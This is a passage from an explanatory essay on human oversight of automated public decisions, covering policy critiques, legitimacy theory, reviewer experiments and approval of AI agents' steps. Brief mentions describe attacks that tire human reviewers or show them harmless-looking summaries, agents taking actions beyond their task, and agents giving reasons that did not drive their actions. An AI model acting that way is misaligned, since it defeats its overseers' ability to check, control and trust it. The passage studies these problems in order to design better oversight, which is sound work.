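Caputo's dossier would help the cleaner only if somebody outside the agency read it and had the power to act on it. Most oversight policies rely instead on an official who works with the system and can overrule it. Several lawyers and political theorists think this asks too much of one person. An official can check a file, but in their view only institutions can decide whether the agency should use the system at all, who may control it, and what happens when the official's checks fail.

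### What the policies ask of a reviewer

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that staff must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

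An agency could get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve" on every stop. To respect the clerk's discretion, it would also have to let the clerk refuse. Meaningful involvement seems to require that the clerk also understand how the system reached its score and weigh other information.

Green's first finding, based on experiments and field studies, is that people mostly can't do this job reliably. This is also to be expected, because agencies tend to buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. This reasoning is strongest when the reviewer has only the information the model had. An official holding the cleaner's payslips has evidence the model lacked, and doesn't need great skill to see that its output was wrong.

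The second finding is that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a score predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court's worries about error and due process return. The court should have asked whether the tool was accurate enough and whether it belonged in sentencing. If an agency trusts a system only because staff will often override it, Green thinks the agency should improve the system or stop using it.

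Better reviewers would not remove this objection. Even if a perfect official restored every wrongly stopped payment, including the cleaner's, the claimants' association would still object to scoring people for fraud because they are poor. Green thinks good reviewing might even make that objection harder to press, since ministers could point to the safeguard.

### Who takes the blame

Detroit police once arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. As Green recounts, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

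The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and whoever decided to use it. An official who has 96 seconds for each file and signs the order stopping the cleaner's payment absorbs blame in the same way. Green would not excuse such officials entirely, but would hold them less responsible if their managers had no evidence that anyone could do the job.

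*Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (Goldenfein, 2026) describes three legal roles for a human overseer: making the final decision, operating the system, and serving as one input in a supply chain. At the benefits agency, an official who signs each stop looks like a final decision-maker, and a technician who watches the software looks like a system operator. A contractor's employee who checks doubtful records might be closer to a supply chain input. Each arrangement gives the overseer a different relationship to the organisation and leaves different people accountable. Goldenfein regards the duty to have an overseer as a management tool that organisations can use to balance efficiency against compliance and to distribute liability.

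Goldenfein also criticises researchers for treating human oversight as one generic thing and for generalising from highly stylised experiments. This is a fair caution about Green's first finding, which groups judges, police officers and welfare staff together. It weakens the point about blame less, because that point depends on who chose the system, not on how well anyone reviews its output.

European law shows how easily responsibility falls on the individual reviewer. The EU's AI Act expects providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause that bias. A warning on the official's screen also does not give them more time than the 96 seconds they have.

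### Evidence first, then approval

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must get permission before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. The agency first writes a report justifying the system. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

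| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit |

To count as trustworthy, an algorithm needs rigorous tests on the task in question, a valid measure of the outcome, and code and data that outsiders can inspect. A program that compares incomes with the £1,500 limit could meet these requirements and run with almost no human involvement. The fraud model would have difficulty meeting them, because it predicts investigators' rulings rather than fraud itself. Deciding what counts as a "good reason" for late reporting would remain mainly a job for people, however good the software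 is.

If the agency wants staff to check the software, it has to show that they can do so. Green suggests laboratory trials with members of the public, then with practitioners, before anyone uses the system on real cases. The benefits agency could give its officials 200 files, plant duplicate wages in 20 of them and publish how many they caught. After the launch, it would record overrides to see, for instance, whether officials were more lenient with some groups than with others.

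The report then goes to the public or its representatives. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish reports on proposed surveillance technology. The city council discusses each report at an open meeting and approves or rejects the proposal. State and federal agencies could use the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and justifies its final version in light of them. The procedure can take years, as Caputo's air-quality example showed, so it would suit the decision to adopt a fraud model better than each later update to the model.

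### Planning for overseers who fail

Green's plan still depends on councillors and auditors, who can fail too. Johann Laux therefore recommends "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can risk trusting a government partly because it faces elections and courts. Laux applies the same reasoning to overseers, who may lack competence or have a reason to do the job badly.

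Six principles follow. Whoever sets up the oversight must justify it, ideally by testing the overseers. Auditors should serve for limited periods, so that they don't come to depend on pleasing one client. Groups should make some decisions, because it is harder to corrupt twelve jurors than one. Every overseeing body should have limited powers and face checks from others. People harmed by poor oversight need a way to appeal or sue. The public should be able to find out how the overseers work and how well they perform.

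Laux acknowledges that these principles can conflict. Rotation may remove an auditor who has just learned how the system works. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes. Suppose three officials each miss 30% of the wrongful flags they see. A majority vote among them misses about 22%. But if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%, and the agency would do better with one official. These figures assume that the officials' mistakes are independent, but three people reading the same tax record on the same screen may all count the cleaner's wages twice.

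Demanding proof that oversight works raises a further difficulty. An agency can count how many planted errors its officials catch. But Laux warns that people may disagree about what a fair outcome is, so evidence that overseers protect rights could give an illusion of certainty.

### Power that its subjects can contest

The argument so far is that individual reviewers make mistakes and take the blame for other people's. The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for outside checks even on an agency that makes no mistakes. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, sets out Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is therefore still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow, and the slave will probably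 behave with that in mind.

The remedy is what Pettit calls "antipower", some reciprocal power over whoever governs one's life. Elections provide some of it. Cohen and Suzor (2024) explain in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that, between elections, Pettit looks to institutions such as courts and ombudsmen, through which citizens can challenge decisions that don't follow the public interest.

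On this account, the second version of the benefit system dominates all 100,000 claimants, including those it pays on time every month. It could stop any claimant's payments, and no claimant could hold anyone accountable for it. A sympathetic official would improve their chances, but they would not be free if they still depended on that official's goodwill.

Hamilton also reports a contrary argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think rule by algorithm could reduce domination because software has no will of its own, removes officials' discretion and doesn't get hungry or proud. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, or the algorithm may simply carry out the will of its creators. Removing the caseworker's arbitrary power likewise helps the cleaner only if that power has not passed intact to whoever controls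 the software.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) applies the term to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by substantially determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. This power is greater when its effects are more serious, when it covers more of a person's life and when fewer people hold it. For example, before COMPAS, people could influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions at once only through legislatures and courts. With COMPAS, the head of the company that developed it could do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

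Lazar argues that such power needs justifying even when its holders use it well, because it threatens individual freedom, social equality and people's ability to govern themselves together. It therefore has to meet three standards, for what it is used for, how it is used and who holds it. The "how" standard includes consistency, understandable reasons, a chance to contest decisions, and review that can lead to the dismissal of people who persistently misuse their power.

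The "who" standard is the easiest to overlook. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google designed the Bluetooth protocol that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most phones. They chose a decentralised version that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance. The objection is that two companies made a choice that public health authorities in democracies were entitled to make. A well-staffed appeals desk would do much to meet the "how" standard at the benefits agency, but it would not show that the right people had set the threshold.

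### Who is entitled to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) call this entitlement legitimacy, and argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse it with other merits. Someone may be a much better investor than a spendthrift friend, and care about the friend's welfare, without being entitled to manage the friend's money. Likewise, accuracy, fairness, efficiency and expertise are good qualities in a decision-maker but don't give anyone the right to decide. The works that Stone and Mittelstadt criticise for tying legitimacy to accuracy include the fairness textbook that described the home-care assessment.

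This directly challenges the better decision argument, which rests on comparing the quality of human and automated decisions. Huq and Coglianese could reply that they mean public agencies that already hold their powers lawfully. Stone and Mittelstadt largely accept this, and say that existing powers need no fresh authority. They are concerned with new relationships of power, which often arise when outside experts build a system and make policy in the process. Parliament authorised the benefits agency to check claims, but it may never have authorised a software contractor to decide that all recorded wages count.

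Stone and Mittelstadt don't think public acceptance settles whether a system is legitimate either, because people can be mistaken about who is entitled to power and may stop questioning a system once it is part of daily life. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) instead defines legitimacy as public acceptance, meaning the widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. On this definition, even an accurate system built with good intentions can lose its legitimacy and provoke resistance. A popular fraud programme run by an unauthorised contractor would be legitimate in Abiri's sense but not in Stone and Mittelstadt's. The practical advice for the cleaner is similar, since Abiri wants an impartial second look at decisions, with remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule.

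Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to establish entitlement. Consent requires information and a reasonable alternative, but the cleaner has no other benefits agency to go to. Public reason requires justifications that no reasonable person would reject. It can support equal basic rights, but reasonable people will disagree over whether to set a threshold at 0.6 or 0.8. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over the decisions that govern them. In practice influence is never equal, so they treat this kind of legitimacy as a matter of degree.

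Legislators and regulators would set limits and experts would work within them, so citizens would not have to vote on software. Insurers set individual premiums in much the same way, under rules made by the state. It is hard to decide which choices are technical. An engineer could present the threshold as a setting to tune, although it determines how many honest people the agency flags. If legislators leave such choices to the experts, they have authorised the system without deciding what matters most to claimants.

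### Majorities, delay and weak institutions

Most voters will never claim the income supplement, so they might approve a system that catches cheats but wrongly stops payments to a small number of people they don't know. Cohen and Suzor point out that the majority may barely notice a threat to a widely shared interest when it falls mainly on a marginalised group. Hamilton similarly warns that a democratic community's moral standards may violate some of its members' freedom. Green's public approval stage is vulnerable to this, although banning some uses outright would help. Claimants would also need rights that a vote can't remove, and a court willing to enforce them against a popular programme.

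Institutions are also slow. Cohen and Suzor list what it took to expose Robodebt: complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage prompted by a whistleblower, class actions, an Ombudsman's investigation, several Senate committee inquiries and a royal commission, which reported in 2023. None of these exposed the scheme alone, which is good evidence for having several overseers. But the scheme had ended years before the royal commission reported, and people who received false debt notices at its start had needed help long before then.

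Green similarly criticizes the right to request human review after an automated decision. This right puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to request a review, and a remedy can take a long time. That is a good reason not to rely on such reviews alone, but they are still needed. A fraud model that had passed every test and been approved in every vote could still flag hundreds of honest people, and its approval would not help the agency identify them.

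An institution can also be too weak to oversee anyone. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council disappeared after the company changed hands. Members of an ethics board at Axon, a police technology company, resigned en masse after the company failed to consult them on plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Cohen and Suzor use such cases to argue that overseers need protection from arbitrary dismissal and from conflicts of interest. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns of a similar weakness in public regulation, because the AI Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors.

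### Plural oversight at the benefits agency

Plural oversight divides the work among several people or bodies that are independent of one another and can disagree. Cohen and Suzor, who write mainly about AI companies, say it requires that the people affected can organise, that power is divided, and that outsiders have information the overseen organisation doesn't control. They want overseers to be "semi-autonomous", meaning free enough to object but still subject to checks themselves.

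Before buying its fraud software, the benefits agency would publish its test results, including how its reviewers performed. Parliament would then approve or reject the system's purpose and the range of permitted thresholds. It could also forbid the agency from ever stopping a payment because of a flag alone.

Once the system was running, an official with the time to read the cleaner's payslips and the authority to clear the flag would review her file. If that official got it wrong, the cleaner could appeal to an officer outside the fraud department, who would have perhaps five working days to decide and could order immediate payment so that she could pay her rent.

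An auditor appointed by parliament for a fixed term would look at the system as a whole. The auditor would sample both flagged and unflagged claimants, and would slip test files with duplicate wages into the officials' queues. The claimants' association would receive public funding and monthly figures on flags and appeals, broken down by payroll company. It could bring a challenge on behalf of everyone affected, and a court could order the agency to stop using a rule and repay those harmed.

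Cohen and Suzor borrow a useful device from the regulation scholar John Braithwaite. In a drug company, a production manager who wants to overrule an adverse finding by quality control needs the chief executive to sign the decision. Likewise, if the auditor reported that the software was counting wages twice and the agency wanted to keep using it, its director would have to sign a published statement of the reasons. This would make it much harder to pass the blame down to the official with 96 seconds.

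None of this works if all the overseers depend on the same evidence, so the appeals officer needs the payslips and the auditor needs data from the payroll companies. Each overseer may also assume that someone else will find the problem, so the agency would have to give each one a specific duty and publish how well they performed it.

The overseers will sometimes disagree for months, and the agency needs a rule for whether payments continue in the meantime. If they continue, delay costs the agency money, which gives it a reason to settle the dispute quickly, but it will sometimes pay a cheat. If they stop, the cleaner goes without the money while she waits, and every additional overseer could make her wait longer.

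## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Even with several overseers, the benefits agency relies first on an official who opens the cleaner's file and decides whether the flag is right. Green concluded that people mostly can't do this reliably. Other experiments have more mixed results. Reviewers may remove an error, leave it alone or add a new one, depending on what they know and how the organisation sets up the job.

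### Teachers checking a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw work with four of five answers right, which deserved 8, and the others saw work with only one right, which deserved 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI grading system had. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were correct, so anyone could find the fair mark by counting.

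When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average. When the mark was labelled as an AI's, the remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and subject, and 0.20 points (14%) larger without the adjustment. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, but the label also mattered more for harsh marks in an analysis of all the teachers together.

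The label explains only a small part of the teachers' mistakes. Even when they thought they were checking a colleague's harsh mark, they left nearly half of a three-point error uncorrected, although they had the right answer in front of them.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology seemed to defer most to the AI's harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers asked about competence only after the marking, and the teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a colleague. Each teacher also marked only one exercise in an online survey, and no real student's grade depended on it. A false flag is a harsh error, so if the result carries over to the benefits agency, reviewers would be slower to correct a false flag against the cleaner when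 they thought it came from a machine.

Other experiments don't find the same pattern. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people sort images of tissue into diseased and healthy, according to which colour of cell was more common, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. People followed the AI about as often when it wrongly reported disease as when it missed it. A false diagnosis isn't strict in the way a low mark is, which may explain the difference from the Greek result. Paoli (2026), in *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, reports that people who reviewed decisions about sharing money between two workers were no more likely to overrule an AI than a human. The reviewers didn't know whether the better-paid worker had earned the extra money or been lucky, so they often couldn't tell whether a decision was unfair. Paoli's second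 study, registered in August 2026, gives reviewers that information.

Vicente and Matute also tested warnings. Participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors helped too. But participants who had both the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than those who did the task without AI.

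### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, on whether reviewers prevent discrimination. First, 528 people added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these "applicants", and earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

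Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals using the fair AI and those using the discriminatory AI followed the AI's recommendations equally often. Even when the recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but this was enough to change the results. Professionals working alone had favoured women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair AI and became a preference for men among those using the discriminatory AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

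Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow even good advice from a machine, and contrast it with automation bias. The distinction may not matter much to people subject to the decisions. These reviewers rejected a lot of useful advice, earning no more than those without AI, and their decisions still reflected some of the AI's discriminatory bias.

Participants' pay gave them a reason to follow the discriminatory AI, because it predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%). In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described a similar pressure at work, where they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. The Joint Research Centre concludes in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that organisations should stop relying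 on individual overseers and build a system that deals with human and machine bias together.

### When review adds errors

Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often the machine is wrong (*e*), what share of its errors the reviewer corrects (*c*), and what share of its correct results the reviewer spoils (*s*). If all errors count equally, review helps when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

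At a threshold of 0.8, 980 of the benefits agency's 1,780 flags are wrong. Suppose an official clears 70% of the wrong flags but also 20% of the right ones. The official corrects 686 errors and adds 160. If the agency then buys a much better model, and only 89 of its 1,780 flags are wrong, the same official, clearing flags at the same rates, corrects 62 errors and adds 338.

A trial at Yale University found something similar. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who worked either alone or with one of 13 language models. Expert graders marked the results out of seven. On analysis and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.5, and people with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. When the models worked alone, the weakest scored around 3.5 and the strongest above 6.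 Merali concludes that people improve weak drafts but make strong ones worse.

That conclusion may be too strong. The participants used a chatbot as they liked and were not given a finished answer to approve. Merali compared their work with answers that the models had produced separately, so some participants may never have seen an answer that would have scored six. Those who did see one had a reason to submit it, since a score of five or more doubled their pay. The tasks were also short, and the models had almost no access to other software.

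People may also correct the wrong outputs. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 students to predict other people's results in a maths test from short profiles, with advice from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources gave almost identical advice. The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. According to the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the students were least likely to adjust the advice that was furthest from the truth, and when they did, they tended to adjust it less.

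*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), an earlier study with the same statistical model, found that people who could adjust the model's forecasts slightly were more willing to use it, and that their forecasts improved as a result. The two findings are consistent because the value of adjustment depends on the alternative. Letting people adjust the forecasts a little helps if they would otherwise ignore the model, but may only add errors if the organisation could simply use the model's answer.

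### What the reviewer knows

The students saw a short profile of each person and had little to add to it, but workers who refill vending machines may have information that no model has, such as that the office next to a machine will be empty for a week. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to use such knowledge at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 machines. An algorithm decided how much of each product to stock, and the researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules.

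| Rule for workers | Stock | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm |

When workers could override the algorithm freely, they cut stock that would have sold. Limiting them to two reductions per machine led them to choose better products to cut. The benefits were largest among experienced workers and for products where the workers' incentives were strongest. Nobody learned anything new from the limit, and the company didn't need to redesign the algorithm or train its staff.

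The agency couldn't safely copy this rule. If each official could clear only two flags a day, the third honest claimant in the queue would lose her money because she came third. The vending company can accept a few badly stocked machines because it cares about total sales, but the cleaner is entitled to a correct decision in her own case. A limit would make more sense for overrides that stop a payment the model would have allowed.

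An official who has the cleaner's payslips is in a similar position to the vending workers, while one who sees only the tax record is closer to the students.

### Reasons that persuade the reviewer

Organisations often try to help reviewers by showing them the machine's reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 early-stage innovations should advance to the next round. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

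Both groups with AI made better decisions than the people working alone. The rationales made evaluators more likely to agree with the AI, particularly when it rejected an idea, but did not improve their decisions further. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales led people to reject unusual ideas with high potential. Evaluators seem to have treated a coherent explanation as evidence that the recommendation was right. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that the rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

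Fairness explanations may work better than rationales. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that people made fairer parole decisions when they saw an explanation of how fair the AI's recommendation was. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, so they knew exactly how biased each recommendation was, which a real parole board would not. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that a fairness explanation gives the reviewer grounds to doubt the recommendation, while a rationale gives reasons to accept it.

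### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of reviewers. The first two are about the technology, the next seven about how people interact with it, and the last three about how people behave.

| Assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, and the crash was fatal |
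| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon, a symptom checker in Britain's health service, missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence the person's judgement | Radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when an AI suggested the wrong category |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a score of suspects' risk of reoffending |
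| The person has the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisory group could not change how it applied the grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down, and two planes crashed |
| The person has the tools to override the system | Poland's employment advisers got results in a form that made them hard to assess |
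| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a faulty system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| The person knows what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
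| The person is able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| The person intends to protect those affected | Robodebt's staff worked to targets that put volume ahead of accuracy |

The EDPS chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how common each failure is. But they do reveal conditions that most experiments leave out, since participants can usually change a result with a few clicks and don't have to answer to a manager afterwards. The EDPS notes that real operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system was right. An official may have to explain to a manager why they cleared someone who was cheating, but may never hear again about an honest claimant they left flagged. This incentive will tend to make officials agree with the machine even if they have no automation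 bias.

The EDPS also wants organisations to give reviewers more time for decisions that need judgement than for simple classification. An official can probably confirm in 96 seconds that a claim includes two wage entries, but may have to phone the employer to find out whether they describe the same wages. Goulas and colleagues are unsure which way time pressure and ambiguity would shift their result, because reviewers might rely more on the machine or more on their own judgement.

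According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), people are also more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. This is called anchoring. The teachers in Greece saw the wrong mark before giving their own, and many of their marks stayed close to it. The agency could hide the score of 0.83 until the official had recorded a view, but this alone would achieve little, because the queue contains only files that the model flagged. The agency would also have to mix in files that the model had not flagged, which would take more of the officials' time.

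### Agents that take many steps

In the examples so far, the reviewer has had one output to check. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a long task with little direction, choosing its own steps and using other software. At the benefits agency, an agent could look up a claimant's tax record, write to her employer, add up her wages, update her file, draft a letter and stop her payment.

Requiring an official to approve every step as a safeguard would be slow, and the official would probably still miss the mistake that matters. If the agent took 40 steps for each of the 1,780 flagged claims, the official would have to make 71,200 approvals, which at ten seconds each would take about five weeks of full-time work. "Add recorded wages for March" is a reasonable step, and nothing in it shows that two of the entries describe the same wages. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden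 Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

Mitchell and colleagues add that users who face a stream of approval prompts stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Over months, users also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills fresh. Mitchell and colleagues base both claims mainly on earlier research on automation, including a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. Evidence on agents in particular is still at an early stage.

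The data on approvals so far support the concern about attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, users approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. Some reports must fall into both groups. The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often people approve steps safely.

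*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives a better idea of what users let through during a simulated day's work. One group in the experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing for each type of action whether the agent could always do it, never do it or had to ask. These rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the task than a standard human-in-the-loop arrangement did. The agent carried out 148 such actions under the rules, and users had personally approved 133 of them. Every use of private data that day went beyond the task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, while 23 chose "ask", which left the decision to a busier moment.

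Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, sometimes with no review when they were rushed. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than careful review, which is a problem for tools that use past approvals to decide what an agent may do next. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a similar loop in training if developers use careless approvals as feedback for later models.

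### Fewer and better checkpoints

One alternative is to approve the agent's plan once instead of each step. This saves effort, but a plan to "check income against tax records" would have looked fine in the cleaner's case. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares methods for reducing fatigue and finds that those in commercial use either let the agent do more without asking or depend on a correctly configured sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. Screening each action for risk and asking only about the dangerous ones could combine low fatigue with high security, but no commercial product did this in May 2026.

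*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's position that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, and reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a central weakness. It also cites work at Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Referring fewer actions to reviewers gives attackers fewer chances to tire them out, but it makes each summary more important.

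The main proposal for public agencies is that the departments using AI agents should oversee them continuously, with central coordination. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) propose this in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, for which they interviewed six officials from German federal, state and local agencies. In these agencies, specialist units for matters such as data protection approve a project when it starts or changes, and can veto it, but rarely follow it afterwards. This doesn't work for agents, which produce too many events for staff to consult a separate unit about each one.

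Schmitz and colleagues also want separate tools for technical experts and for staff who know the subject, and screens that non-technical officials have helped design. An agent should be able to hand a case to a person when an old computer system or a paper file leaves it without all the relevant information. Six interviews in one country are weak evidence. The officials interviewed also said that staff outside digital units already had heavy workloads and few digital skills. Oversight becomes less independent when it is given to the department that uses the agent, because that department benefits from the agent's speed. Schmitz and colleagues accept that some central oversight probably has to remain.

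At the benefits agency, the agent could read records and draft letters, since officials can easily undo those steps, but it would have to stop before changing anyone's payment. The official would then see the consequence and the evidence together, for example, that the supplement stops on Friday because recorded wages doubled in March, and that two employers reported the same amount. With ten minutes and a phone, the official could probably find out whether the same wages were recorded twice. Mitchell and colleagues would also protect officials' attention and skills by rotating them, training them to recognise fatigue and having them keep practising the underlying work. Each official might decide some claims every week without the agent.

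### Accuracy and answerability

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether review improves results. Agencies also have reviewers so that somebody can explain a decision to the person affected and change it if the explanation doesn't hold up. A reviewer can be good for one purpose and useless for the other. Limiting overrides improved the vending company's results, but the company didn't owe anyone an explanation for a missing product. An official who is no more accurate than the fraud model can still meet the cleaner, hear about the payroll company and restore her money.

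A human's approval doesn't ensure that anyone can answer for a decision. If a teacher leaves the AI's mark of 5 in place and the student points out that four of the five answers are right, the teacher can't defend the mark but can see the mistake and correct it. An official who approved 71,200 steps will not remember the one that added up the cleaner's wages. The agent's own account may not help, because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions. A reviewer who can't reconstruct a decision can do little except deflect accountability for it, and the EDPS warns organisations against using human reviewers for that purpose.

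Asking people whether a process seems fair doesn't measure answerability either. In a study of 223 people, Yurrita and colleagues varied several characteristics of human intervention. Of these, only the reviewer's profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest people thought the reviewer was, and their views of the reviewer's ability and honesty in turn affected how fair they found the process. An agency might therefore seem fairer by presenting reviewers with more impressive profiles, without becoming more answerable.

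A better test would have someone in the cleaner's position question reviewers about decisions they had already made. Researchers could record whether the reviewers could give their grounds, noticed their mistakes and changed the result. If agencies found that routine checks improved neither accuracy nor the answers people got, they could use the time for hearings instead, but it would cover only a small share of the people wrongly flagged. Checking 1,780 flags for 96 seconds each takes about 47 hours. That is enough for two-hour hearings with 23 people, and the model wrongly flags 980.

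## Whether explanations let a person overturn a decision

A two-hour hearing helps the cleaner only if she knows what to bring to it. The usual proposal is for the agency to explain how its software reached the decision, so that she can find the mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the standard types of explanation can't show that a particular decision is wrong, and that people need other kinds of evidence.

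### What makes a refusal wrong

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who they are. It estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from features such as income and debts, and lends if the chance is above a threshold, for example 0.8. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about the same applicant:

1. The *normatively correct* decision matches the true outcome. If *y* is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who wouldn't, the bank should lend when *y* = 1.
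2. The *epistemically correct* decision matches the evidence. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, and *τ* is the threshold, the bank should lend when *p*(*x*) > *τ*.
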